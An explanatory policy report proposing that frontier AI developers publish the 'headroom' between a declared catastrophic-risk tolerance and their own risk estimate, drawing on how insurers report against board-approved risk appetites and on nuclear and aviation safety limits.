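# Reporting how far an AI developer's catastrophic risk lies below its declared tolerance

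## What is proposed, and what a reader needs to know first

Headroom is the distance between the highest catastrophic risk an AI developer declares it will accept and the risk it estimates it poses. Suppose a company defines a catastrophe as an event in which one of its AI models plays a material part and more than 1,000 people die. The company declares that it will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an event in any year. It estimates the chance, with its precautions in place, at 1 in 100,000 a year. The estimate is ten times lower than the limit, so the company reports its headroom as a factor of ten. Six months later, it has newer models, estimates the chance at 1 in 20,000 a year and reports a factor of two. No catastrophe has happened and the company is still within its limit, but the two reports together show how much closer to the limit it has come.

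Insurers already report in roughly this way, against limits that their boards approve in a risk appetite statement. Under the proposal, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, would do something similar.

### The terms

In safety engineering, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) prefer this definition to the looser one in general management standards, where risk is any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, good or bad.

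*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a proposed system for monitoring AI products in use, combines probability and severity by multiplying them. It multiplies the harm L(ω) of each possible outcome ω by its probability p(ω) and adds up the products to get the expected harm, R = Σ L(ω) p(ω). This measure can give the same value to a catastrophe and a much smaller harm. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 10 chance of a single death both come to 0.1 expected deaths, though few people would call the single death a catastrophe. The company in the opening example instead fixes the severity by defining the event, so that only the probability can vary. Its tolerance and its estimate are then probabilities of the same event over the same length of time, so one can compare them directly.

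A risk tolerance is the highest level of a specified risk that an organisation declares it will accept. Ziosi and colleagues report that in British nuclear power, for example, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year counts as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators set those limits, whereas an AI developer would for now set its own.

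A safeguard is anything the developer does to make the harm less likely or less severe. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, separates two kinds in its review of developers' safety policies. The first kind stops people from using a deployed model for dangerous ends, and the second secures the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

The risk estimate is the developer's own figure or rating for the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Risk managers call this the residual risk, and the risk before any safeguards the inherent risk. For example, a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen may carry a high inherent risk. A filter that blocks such requests may remove most of that risk, but someone who steals the weights can run the model without the filter. A residual figure that leaves out the chance of theft is therefore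 too low.

Most developers currently use capability thresholds rather than a risk tolerance. These thresholds are levels of model ability that would pose severe risk and that oblige the developer to add safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks, for instance, covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws. Ziosi and colleagues describe capability thresholds as a proxy for risk that often neglects circumstances outside the model, such as who is trying to attack whom. Strong safeguards can keep the risk low even when a model is far past a threshold, while a model just short of it can still do damage if its developer releases it to millions of people without safeguards. The distance to a capability threshold is therefore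 not headroom, though the two are easy to confuse.

### Why a self-assessment needs a yardstick

Supervisors require insurers to assess their own risks regularly, and insurers can compare their own figures with the amount of capital their regulator requires them to hold. An insurer with €300 million of eligible capital and a requirement of €200 million has a solvency ratio of 150 per cent, which a reader can interpret without relying on the insurer's description of its financial strength.

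No regulator has set an amount of capital that an AI developer must hold against a catastrophe. Capital would be a poor measure anyway, because the harm would fall mostly on people outside the company and much of it would be beyond compensation. When a developer writes that its catastrophic risk is low or acceptable, the reader can't tell what level it is being compared with. The forum post *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* gives an example from Anthropic's evaluation report on its model Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy dangerous models except under a standard that "brings risks to society below acceptable levels", but gave no figure for those levels.

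*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a developer that decides its safeguards are good enough has already chosen a risk tolerance, even if it does not think of it that way, but most outsiders cannot see what that tolerance is. This seems a good answer to the objection that a company can manage risk well without writing a number down. The paper also warns that as models become more capable and safeguards harder to build, a company without a stated limit can accept a little more risk with each release without ever having to admit it.

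California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act fill part of the gap by defining how severe a catastrophic harm must be. As summarised in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), they require companies to mitigate risks of materially contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in damage. They leave open how probable such harm may be before a company has to stop, and headroom can't be calculated without that limit. Developers haven't supplied it either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers and found none that expressed its tolerance as a product of severity and probability.

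A declared tolerance would substitute for the missing limit from outside the company. It would be a weaker substitute, because the company bound by the limit also writes it, but it would give other people a written, dated commitment by which to judge the company's later decisions.

### Who has proposed which part

Different authors have proposed the parts of this measure separately. Campos and colleagues ask developers to state a tolerance and keep their risk below it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung had already examined in 2024 how AI companies could use risk thresholds, which are much the same as tolerances. Anterola and colleagues build on that work by proposing common minimum thresholds that outsiders could compare and audit. The practice of reporting at intervals against a declared limit comes from insurers.

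Several existing or proposed rules come close to requiring developers to report this distance. The closest official one is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act; the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the relevant text. Developers that sign the Code must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, though a verbal rating such as "moderate" is enough. They must then decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in the assessment, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail. They must describe the margin in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees them, and for their most capable models update the whole report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

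On paper, this is most of what headroom requires, but the scale is different. Signatories normally have to define their risk tiers by what a model can do. They can also add risk estimates but don't have to, so a developer can satisfy the Code with a margin measured in capability, without stating the highest probability of harm it would accept.

An earlier version of Anthropic's policy had the same limitation. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a critique from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, quotes a clause that required Anthropic to argue that a capability threshold was "sufficiently far away". Anthropic had to report its distance from a level of ability rather than a level of risk. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026.

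Banerjee and Raju take an engineering approach. They give an AI system a "risk budget", which limits the risk that each of three components (its data, hardware and models) may contribute, and they continually update the risk estimates from the system's behaviour. Headroom also compares an estimate with a limit. But their method automatically controls a single product while it runs, and a company's account of all its catastrophic risk would have to cover things outside the scope of such monitoring, including models that the company uses only internally.

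Those internal models are also the reason for reporting on a regular schedule. Developers have usually published safety information when they release a model, which leaves out the models they run internally for months before release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that reports should instead be regular because the risk from internal use is continuous.

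### What the measure depends on

A headroom figure is informative only if the tolerance stays fixed, the risk estimate is trustworthy, and the reader can check both.

A company can increase the reported figure without making anything safer by raising its tolerance. If it raises the limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a factor of ten becomes a factor of a hundred. It can get a similar effect with the same limit by redefining the catastrophe as one with more than 10,000 deaths, since the larger event is less probable and the estimate falls. There is also no agreed level to keep a company from moving its tolerance. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which questioned 166 experts, began from the observation that it was unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how anyone should set them.

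Some tolerances would change without any decision by the company. Many developers consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline such as competitors' models. If those models become more dangerous, the baseline rises, and a company can keep to the same marginal limit while the total risk grows. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk across the industry could increase this way without anyone detecting it.

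The estimate is harder to trust, because no one has a record of AI catastrophes from which to count frequencies. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage worldwide each year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Even for this existing harm, the interval spans a factor of ten, as much as the entire headroom in the opening example. To estimate how much AI would add, they use their own values, which they offer only as illustrations. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support a numerical threshold at all. Another problem is that the company making the estimate benefits from a low one. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that reports to regulators set out the strongest counterarguments to their own safety conclusions,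 which would at least show readers what to question.

Anyone can check whether a published tolerance has changed by comparing this year's document with last year's. The risk estimate is harder to check because it rests on tests that companies often run internally with proprietary methods. Anterola and colleagues point out that this makes it hard for third parties to verify even whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, which is a simpler question than how probable a catastrophe is. Publishing everything would be difficult because some of the details would help an attacker or a competitor. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests two versions, a general report for the public and a fuller one for regulators or independent evaluators. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* would add a technical annex with the prompts, the software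 around the model and the scoring rules, so that someone else could repeat the tests. Under either arrangement, most people could check the tolerance themselves but would have to trust those with access to the fuller material about the estimate.

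## How insurers declare a risk appetite and report against it

An insurer's board decides how much risk the company may take. Managers divide that amount among the parts of the business, measure the risk each part is taking, and act if a part comes too close to its limit. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, defines these steps in its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013). The FSB wrote the principles chiefly for institutions whose failure could damage the whole financial system, but considers them relevant to insurers and banks generally.

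### From the board's decision to a limit

The FSB defines risk capacity as the most risk an institution could take with its present resources before breaching its capital requirements or its obligations to customers and others. Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk the institution is willing to take within that capacity. The institution sets out its appetite in a written risk appetite statement and uses risk limits to divide it among business lines, subsidiaries and types of risk. Its risk profile is an assessment of the risk it is actually taking at a given time.

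The principles avoid the word "tolerance" because authors use it in slightly different senses. But they call for a statement of the maximum risk the institution will operate within, both overall and for each material risk. That maximum corresponds to an AI developer's declared risk tolerance, and the risk profile corresponds to the developer's risk estimate. The insurer's headroom is the difference between its maximum and its risk profile.

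The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets international standards for supervising insurers, gives examples of common risk appetite statements in its *Thematic note on how to build a risk-based solvency (RBS) regime* (2026). Some contain a number, such as a maximum loss from a single catastrophic event, or a buffer large enough to stay fully covered after a 1-in-20 stress. Others are verbal, such as a "very low appetite" for reputational damage. An insurer can't report how far it is from a "very low appetite" the way it can for a loss limit of €100 million.

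Suppose a property insurer's board will accept a loss of at most €100 million from any single storm. Its executives divide this into €60 million for houses and €40 million for commercial buildings. The limits can't add up to more than €100 million, because one storm could hit both. The company estimates that the worst storm it plans for would cost it €45 million on houses and €38 million on commercial buildings, after its own insurers have paid their share. The total of €83 million leaves €17 million of headroom.

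The commercial team then asks to insure a port, which would add €5 million to the loss. The port would take the team past its own limit but leave the company within the board's limit. Under the FSB principles, managers can transfer the unused part of the limit for houses to commercial buildings, with approval from senior management and the board where appropriate. The principles also warn against setting limits strictly by comparison with competitors.

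If a team breaches its limit, its head must promptly tell the chief risk officer and senior management. The chief risk officer reports the breach to the chief executive and the board if it could make the whole institution exceed its risk appetite. The chief executive maintains a policy for informing the supervisor of serious breaches. Executives should also act when an exposure is close to a limit. Internal auditors or other independent assessors check whether staff are identifying and reporting breaches.

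Under the principles, the institution chooses what action to take. The property insurer could buy more reinsurance, stop selling policies on one stretch of coast, or ask the board for a larger limit. The FSB expects a board to discuss any material change to its risk appetite with its supervisors.

### The Own Risk and Solvency Assessment

The Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA) shows supervisors how an insurer's risk compares with its appetite. In the European Union, every insurer and reinsurer must carry one out under Article 45 of the Solvency II Directive, the main law on insurers' finances. *Own risk and solvency assessment*, a page from the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, reproduces the article. The insurer must assess how much capital it needs overall, given its risks, its strategy and the risk tolerance limits it has approved. It must also assess whether it meets its capital requirements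 continuously, and how far its risks depart from the assumptions behind the official calculation of those requirements. An insurer whose customers nearly all live in one flood-prone valley might hold all the capital the standard formula requires and still need more.

EIOPA's *Overall solvency needs*, which reproduces a more detailed regulation, requires the assessment to include risks that insurers could face if their strategy or the economy changed.

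Article 45 has so far required insurers to carry out an ORSA "regularly", and without delay after any significant change in their risks. Directive 2025/2 changes "regularly" to once a year, but small and simple insurers and some captives (insurers that a company owns to cover its own group) may do it every two years. Insurers must still repeat the assessment after a significant change. The directive also requires them to consider pandemics, climate change and other mass-scale catastrophes, and to assess whether they could pay what they owe under stress. These amendments take effect on 30 January 2027, according to a legal update on Mondaq.

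Article 45 doesn't name anyone who must sign the assessment. The IAIS note describes how one insurer might handle approval:

1. The risk management function runs the assessment with the compliance and actuarial functions.
2. The head of the actuarial function validates the results and gives an opinion on the company's internal capital targets.
3. A risk management committee challenges the results.
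4. The board and its risk committee approve the capital targets.
5. The chief risk officer approves the final report.
6. Internal audit gives an opinion on the procedures.

A Conventus Law chapter on British and European practice adds that the board should itself challenge the assumptions behind the capital calculation and the minutes should record its discussions.

The results go to the supervisor and, after the board has approved them, to the relevant staff. American supervisors define the ORSA as a confidential document. European insurers publish a separate annual report on solvency and financial condition, which states how much capital the insurer has and how much the law requires. If the insurer fell significantly short during the year, the report must disclose the shortfall, even if the insurer has since corrected it, and explain its cause and remedy. Under the amended directive on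 EUR-Lex, most insurers must also have the published balance sheet audited.

Under Article 45, the ORSA is not used to calculate a capital requirement. An insurer that reports an uncomfortable result therefore doesn't automatically have to raise more money, which gives it less reason to make the result look better. According to the IAIS note, insurers will disclose emerging risks and poor projections openly only if they don't expect the supervisor to punish them for doing so.

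### A published range and the distance to its edge

An insurer's own targets sit above the Solvency Capital Requirement. EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* defines this requirement as the Value-at-Risk of the insurer's basic own funds (roughly, assets minus liabilities) at a 99.5 per cent confidence level over one year. If an insurer simulates the coming year 100,000 times and loses more than €200 million of its own funds in exactly 500 runs, its requirement is €200 million, an amount its losses should exceed in only one year out of 200. The calculation covers underwriting, market, credit and operational risks, but excludes risks from strategic decisions and damage to reputation.

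SCOR, a French reinsurer, publishes a target range well above this requirement. It reported a solvency ratio of 215 per cent at the end of 2025, against an "optimal range" of 185 to 220 per cent (SCOR, 2026). A news report estimates the ratio at 221 per cent at the end of the third quarter of 2026 (Turpin, 2026). The ratio was therefore 30 percentage points above the bottom of the range at the end of 2025 and an estimated 36 points above it nine months later.

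An insurer with a capital requirement of €200 million and SCOR's latest ratio would have €442 million of capital. It could lose €72 million before its ratio fell to 185 per cent, the bottom of the range, and another €170 million before its capital fell to the legal requirement. Its ratio could also fall to 185 per cent without any losses if it sold more policies or bought riskier investments, and its requirement rose by about a fifth to €239 million.

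The ratio also does not translate directly into a probability of ruin. At 221 per cent, the insurer would exhaust its capital only if it lost 2.21 times the 1-in-200-year loss. If losses followed a bell curve centred on zero, the chance of that would be below 1 in 100 million a year. If extreme losses were more common, so that a loss twice as large was still a quarter as likely, the chance would be about 1 in 1,000. The same 36 points could therefore represent very different amounts of safety.

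The distance between an insurer's risk and its tolerance on the reporting date also may not show how quickly that distance could disappear. The IAIS note illustrates this with two invented companies, a life insurer facing a change in interest rates and a small property and motor insurer facing a surge in claims.

| | Life insurer | Property and motor insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvency ratio | 145% | 180% |
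| Company's own target | 160% | 150% |
| Distance from target | 15 points below | 30 points above |
| Ratio after the shock | 120% | 90% |

The life insurer is below its target but would still have more capital than the law requires after its shock. The other company is comfortably above its target, but its shock would leave it below the legal requirement. A reader who saw only each company's distance from its target would probably worry about the wrong one. The comparison is rough because the note doesn't give the probability of either shock, but it is a good argument for publishing a stressed figure next to the current one.

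SCOR's latest ratio is slightly above the top of its range. Insurers have a reason to set an upper limit, since excess capital lowers the return to shareholders. A tolerance for catastrophic AI risk wouldn't need a similar limit on how far risk can fall below it, because nobody would object to a developer's chance of causing a thousand deaths being too low. People might still object to the cost of the precautions.

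An insurer near the bottom of its range can raise capital or reduce its risk. Insurance Business' *SCOR extends contingent capital program through 2028* reports that SCOR has arranged one source of capital in advance. It has issued warrants, contracts under which a bank would automatically buy new shares if certain events occurred between 2026 and 2028. The triggers concern disasters and SCOR's share price rather than a fall below 185 per cent. The arrangement is still an example of a firm commitment to act, because once a trigger occurs, SCOR has no further decision to make.

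A company can change its target range. SCOR's range was part of its strategic plan Forward 2026, and on 3 December 2026 the company launched that plan's successor, Uplift 2029 (SCOR, 2026). It raised its target for return on equity from more than 12 per cent a year to more than 14 per cent, and described its balance sheet as stronger, its reserves as more prudent and its earnings as more diversified. A higher return target can lead a company to accept more risk, so a new plan is a good time for outsiders to check whether the solvency limits have also changed.

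Insurers can also change their limits when conditions get worse. The IAIS note describes a 2024 pilot of the ORSA in Peru, in which a standard capital model served as a reference for insurers' risk appetite and tolerance levels. Insurers could recalibrate those levels under adverse conditions. A limit offers little protection in a crisis if the insurer can loosen it then, though there may be sound reasons to recalibrate, such as a model that no longer fits the market.

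### How well the practice works

Most of the available evidence concerns the quality of the process rather than whether it prevents failures. In an older survey of financial firms, PwC (2017) found "markedly divergent" practices in how firms applied their risk appetite frameworks and linked them to other decisions. So two firms could have similar risk appetite statements but differ greatly in how much they used them.

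The FSB observed that some boards merely received or noted a risk appetite statement that senior management had approved, and that boards that approved the statement themselves tended to understand it better. This may partly be because more engaged boards insist on approving it. The FSB advises supervisors to read minutes and question directors to check that the board did not approve managers' recommendations without scrutiny.

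The same worry applies to the ORSA. The IAIS note warns that insurers may at first view it as a compliance exercise, done because the supervisor demands it. Hausruckinger and Hanika (2026), in *Emerging Risks in EU and U.S. Insurance Regulation*, also caution that some insurers may treat it this way. Neither source establishes how common the problem is.

The IAIS note gives some reasons for weak reports. The first ORSA takes a lot of work, so insurers often hire outsiders to write it and don't build their own expertise. Many insurers struggle to document how their risk appetite fits their strategy, or to show that they monitor risks and correct problems. Because each report follows the insurer's own business, reports are long and hard to compare. Supervisory staff who don't understand the purpose of the reports also review them inconsistently.

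The note recommends that supervisors require senior managers and the board to take an active part in the ORSA, and meet them to discuss the findings. It reports that ORSAs improve as insurers gain experience and supervisors give feedback, and that supervisors often use a structured checklist to assess them. A checklist makes it easy to find missing sections, but it seems likely to encourage the attitude the note discourages.

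A 2021 evaluation, summarised in a European Commission document, found Solvency II broadly effective and coherent. It also found that insurers' solvency positions were too volatile in the short term, despite tools meant to dampen this volatility. A change of a few points in SCOR's ratio may therefore not reflect a change in how safely the company behaves.

Hausruckinger and Hanika find a more serious weakness in the treatment of new risks. Capital standards use risk factors and scenarios that regulators calibrate on historical data, so they capture risks with little history poorly. They cite asbestos claims, Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the 2008 financial crisis as emerging risks that disrupted insurers. They also argue that managers under pressure for short-term results may spend too little on preparing for rare, severe and distant events, particularly when outsiders can't easily verify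 the preparation. They consider the ORSA one of the better tools for such risks because it is forward-looking, provided supervisors make sure the results lead to action.

### What AI developers could adopt

An AI developer could copy much of the procedure without waiting for better science. Its board could approve the tolerance and record its reasons, and someone outside the team that estimated the risk could check the estimate. The developer could report on a fixed schedule and again after any significant change, such as the internal use of a much more capable model or the theft of model weights. The report could also look ahead, as an ORSA does, and cover models the company plans to build as well as those it already runs.

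A developer could also decide in advance what it will do as the estimate approaches the tolerance. A commitment to suspend internal use of a model if the estimate reached a stated level would resemble SCOR's warrants, except that the developer itself would judge whether the trigger had occurred. Some insurance supervisors require an ORSA with tracked changes from the previous year, and the same practice in developers' reports would make it easy for outsiders to spot an altered tolerance. A rule like the European one on disclosing shortfalls would require a developer to disclose a breach even if it had fixed the problem before the next report.

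Insurers' numbers are much harder for an AI developer to copy. The 99.5 per cent standard works tolerably for storms and car accidents because insurers have long records of both. Without such records, a developer could report a ratio in the same form as a solvency ratio, but it would not be as precise.

Insurers can also add a flood loss to an investment loss because both are in euros, and outsiders can compare insurers because the law defines the solvency ratio. *Solvency & Reinsurance in Europe*, SCOR's review of insurers' public reports, could therefore calculate a median ratio of 227 per cent for the end of 2025, 12 percentage points above SCOR's own. A median headroom for AI developers would not be meaningful if each defined catastrophe differently.

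Money also allows insurers to pass risk on. The same review estimates that an insurer can reduce its capital requirement by €325,000 by handing €1 million of premiums and the associated risks to a reinsurer. A developer might buy insurance against legal claims, but this would not reduce the chance that its model helps someone cause an epidemic.

Finally, an insurer sets its appetite above a minimum set by law. If SCOR's board picked too low a range, the law would still require a ratio of at least 100 per cent, and the supervisor could intervene if SCOR fell below it. An AI developer's board has no such minimum. It could declare a tolerance of 1 in 100 a year for an event that kills thousands of people, report that its risk was well below that, and still comply with its own procedure.

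## What a declared tolerance must specify

Suppose an AI developer's board declares that it will keep its catastrophic risk below 1 in 10,000. This statement has no definite meaning until the board also specifies the type of harm, how large the harm must be, and the period the limit covers. The board must also say whether the limit applies to one model, the whole company or the whole industry, and whether it covers all of the risk or only the part the company adds.

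### What "less than 1 in 10,000" leaves open

A declared tolerance must specify the harm it covers. A tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year for human extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year in a world of eight billion people. No large developer could meet the same limit for any cyberattack in which someone used its model, because such attacks already happen.

The board must also say which routes to the harm its tolerance covers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from American rocket launches. The industry used to apply a limit of 30 in a million to each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later switched to a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is about the same total. An AI developer that applied 1 in 10,000 separately to biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over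 its models would accept a total risk of about 3 in 10,000.

A declared tolerance must also specify the period it covers. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year allows a chance of about 0.3 per cent over thirty years, and the same limit per month allows about twelve times as much risk. Koessler and colleagues think twelve months might suit a company's business cycle, but point out that developing a biological weapon can take longer. If someone starts work on a weapon with a model's help this year and releases it in three years' time, a limit on harm that occurs this year would not count the attack. The board could include such attacks by counting harm that results from what the company did during the year, whenever it occurs.

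If a limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to each model, a company with five models at the limit may accept a total risk of about 5 in 10,000. If it applies to each company, ten companies at the limit together create a risk of about 1 in 1,000. The distinction between company and industry risk was central to the latest revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The earlier policy committed Anthropic to reducing the absolute risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, because the overall risk depends on several developers.

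Finally, the board must say whether it is limiting total or added risk. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) cites research suggesting that the chance of a catastrophic biological event may be around 1 in 100 a year even without AI. With that baseline, a developer could not promise to keep the total below 1 in 10,000, but it could promise to add less than 1 in 10,000, which would let the total rise from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent. A promise to raise the existing risk by less than one ten-thousandth of its current level would be a hundred times stricter, limiting the added risk to 1 in a million.

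Koessler and colleagues prefer to state the increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. Anderson-Samways and colleagues agree, and add that a company with a relative limit could choose whichever estimate of the baseline suited it.

Any limit on added risk also needs a date for the baseline. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI judges how much a model helps a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon by comparison with the tools available in 2021. For help with novel weapons, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon have used a moving baseline, comparing their models with whatever tools were currently available, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025),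 a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. A fixed baseline prevents the gradual rise in total risk that a moving one allows, but it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others take fewer precautions. Koessler and colleagues warn against including systems that competitors are likely to release in the baseline, because each company could then behave recklessly on the grounds that it expects the others to.

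Two smaller gaps are which causes of harm the tolerance covers and where the harm must occur. Koessler and colleagues think the legal "but for" test, which counts any harm that would not have happened without the model, would by itself include too many cases in which the model contributed only marginally. They suggest counting harm that comes directly from developing, releasing or using a model. This would include attacks by malicious users but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. They also think the tolerance may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, because developers sell their services globally.

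A board that filled these gaps might write: "The chance that our development, use or release of AI models this year, including any theft of them, will materially contribute to a single event that kills more than 1,000 people, anywhere and at any later date, is less than 1 in 10,000." It would add that the limit covers all its models together and makes no deduction for harm that competitors' models could have caused anyway. Two readers would probably agree about what would breach this limit.

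### From a tolerance to thresholds for models and safeguards

Campos and colleagues prefer a tolerance expressed as probability times severity per unit of time, with numbers for both, such as less than an X per cent chance of $Y million in economic damage a year. Where severity is hard to quantify, they accept a numerical limit on the probability of a harmful scenario described in words. One of their examples is a chance of at most 10 per cent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

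"Probability times severity" is a slightly misleading name for the numerical form, because the example from Campos and colleagues specifies probability and severity separately. This avoids the weakness of expected harm, which can be the same for a catastrophe and a much smaller but likelier loss. The scenario form is easier to write today but leaves more room for interpretation. For example, "damage to critical infrastructure" could mean a local power cut lasting an hour or a national one lasting a month.

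An engineer cannot tell from either form whether a particular model is safe enough to release. Campos and colleagues therefore translate the tolerance into pairs of thresholds for indicators that a developer can measure. A key risk indicator is a proxy for risk, usually a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. Once the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet the threshold paired with it.

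In a fictional example from the paper, a developer whose model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, must protect the model to level 3 on a published security scale. This protection is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent a year.

To set such a pair, the developer divides its tolerance among the types of risk, as an insurer's board divides a loss limit among its teams. A developer that mainly wants to improve its models' coding might give a larger share to cyberattacks. The developer then breaks each harmful scenario into steps and asks experts how a model of a given ability would change the probability of each step. For instance, the experts could name the task a model would have to complete to add 10 percentage points to a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company. The developer uses a set of such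 tasks as the test.

Suppose the experts conclude that a model scoring 60 per cent would, without safeguards, create a 5 per cent chance a year of the $500 million loss. To bring this below 1 per cent, the safeguards must remove more than four-fifths of the risk. If the developer lowered its tolerance to 0.5 per cent, the safeguards would have to remove more than nine-tenths. If the best available safeguards removed only half, the developer could keep to 1 per cent only with models whose risk without safeguards was below 2 per cent. Choosing any two of the tolerance, the model's ability and the strength of the safeguards therefore determines the third. Campos and colleagues observe that few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so in practice developers mostly have to adjust how capable their models are. If the safeguards fall short, development must stop until they improve.

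The control indicators cover theft, misuse and the model's own behaviour. A developer could measure protection against misuse by counting how often users get round its restrictions each month. For very capable models, Campos and colleagues would also require positive evidence that the model won't cause harm by itself. When they wrote in early 2025, no one could supply that evidence with high confidence.

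The weakest link is between a test score and real harm, which Campos and colleagues admit is still hard to quantify. Koessler and colleagues take this difficulty more seriously, recommending that developers use a risk tolerance to help choose capability thresholds but rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. Under their approach, a company could keep a threshold that appeared to allow too much risk if it had good reason to distrust the risk estimate or if the model offered substantial benefits.

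Caution about relying on risk estimates is reasonable because the estimates are poor. But a tolerance is a weak limit if a company can override it whenever it distrusts the estimate, especially when the company also produces the estimate. The limit would be stronger if the company had to publish its reasons each time it overrode the tolerance.

### Lower limits for larger harms

A single limit on the probability of more than 1,000 deaths does not distinguish between an event that kills 1,001 people and one that kills a hundred million. Regulators often avoid this problem by setting several limits, with a lower probability for larger harms. They plot these limits on an F/N diagram, with the number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of events with at least that many deaths, F, on the vertical axis. The limit is a line that slopes downwards.

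One simple line is F(N) = C / Nᵃ. The constant C sets how strict the limit is overall, and the exponent a sets how quickly it tightens as the death toll rises. The table shows two invented lines that start from the same limit for events with at least ten deaths.

| Deaths in one event | Limit per year if a = 1 | Limit per year if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
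| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

With a = 1, an event ten times larger must be ten times rarer, so the regulator treats one disaster with a thousand deaths as roughly equivalent to a hundred accidents with ten deaths each. With a = 2, the larger event must be a hundred times rarer. A regulator might choose the steeper line because a large disaster can overwhelm hospitals and governments, while the same number of deaths spread across many small accidents would not.

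A company complies only if its estimate is below the line at every size of event. It could be well within the limit for events with ten deaths but over it for events with a thousand. A line seems better suited to AI than a single limit because the worst scenarios are so much worse than the merely catastrophic ones. But it requires several estimates instead of one, and those for the largest events would be the least reliable.

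### How other fields chose their levels

The US Federal Aviation Administration set a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues convert this into one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane. Aviation engineers usually trace the figure to older accident records. Airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those came from faults in the plane's systems. Designers therefore aimed for no more than one such accident per ten million hours. They assumed that a plane had about a hundred possible catastrophic faults and gave each an equal share of that total. The limit therefore applies to each fault separately and leaves out pilot error. Reading it as the limit for the whole plane makes it look a hundred times stricter than it is.

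According to Koessler and colleagues, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed its safety goals in 1983, it compared the risks of nuclear power with those of coal, the competing way of generating electricity. One goal covers individuals within a mile of a plant, and another the population within 50 miles. The commission uses the goals to judge whether nuclear plants in general need new safety requirements.

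*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, gives the figures that American reactor operators must meet in practice. Per reactor-year, the chance of damage to the core must be below 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. A country with 100 reactors exactly at the core-damage limit would average one damaged core a century. Core damage doesn't necessarily hurt anyone, but it is a step towards a release. An AI developer could set a separate limit on the probability that its models are stolen. Koessler and colleagues expect the probability of such intermediate events to be easier to estimate than that of the final harm, but think it is harder to decide what probability to accept for them.

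Britain's national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, considered the risks that people accept in everyday activities such as driving. The British approach uses two limits. For nuclear power, the limits on the risk of a member of the public dying are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per plant-year. Above the upper limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Operators make this case for each plant, and the nuclear regulator judges each case individually, so the numerical limits have less influence than in the United States.

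The British rule addresses a problem with having a single limit, though critics call the rule vague and say it can stifle innovation. With a single limit, a developer whose risk was a tenth of that limit might conclude that it had done enough, even if a cheap precaution would halve the risk. Under the British rule, it would have to take the precaution unless its risk was already below the lower limit.

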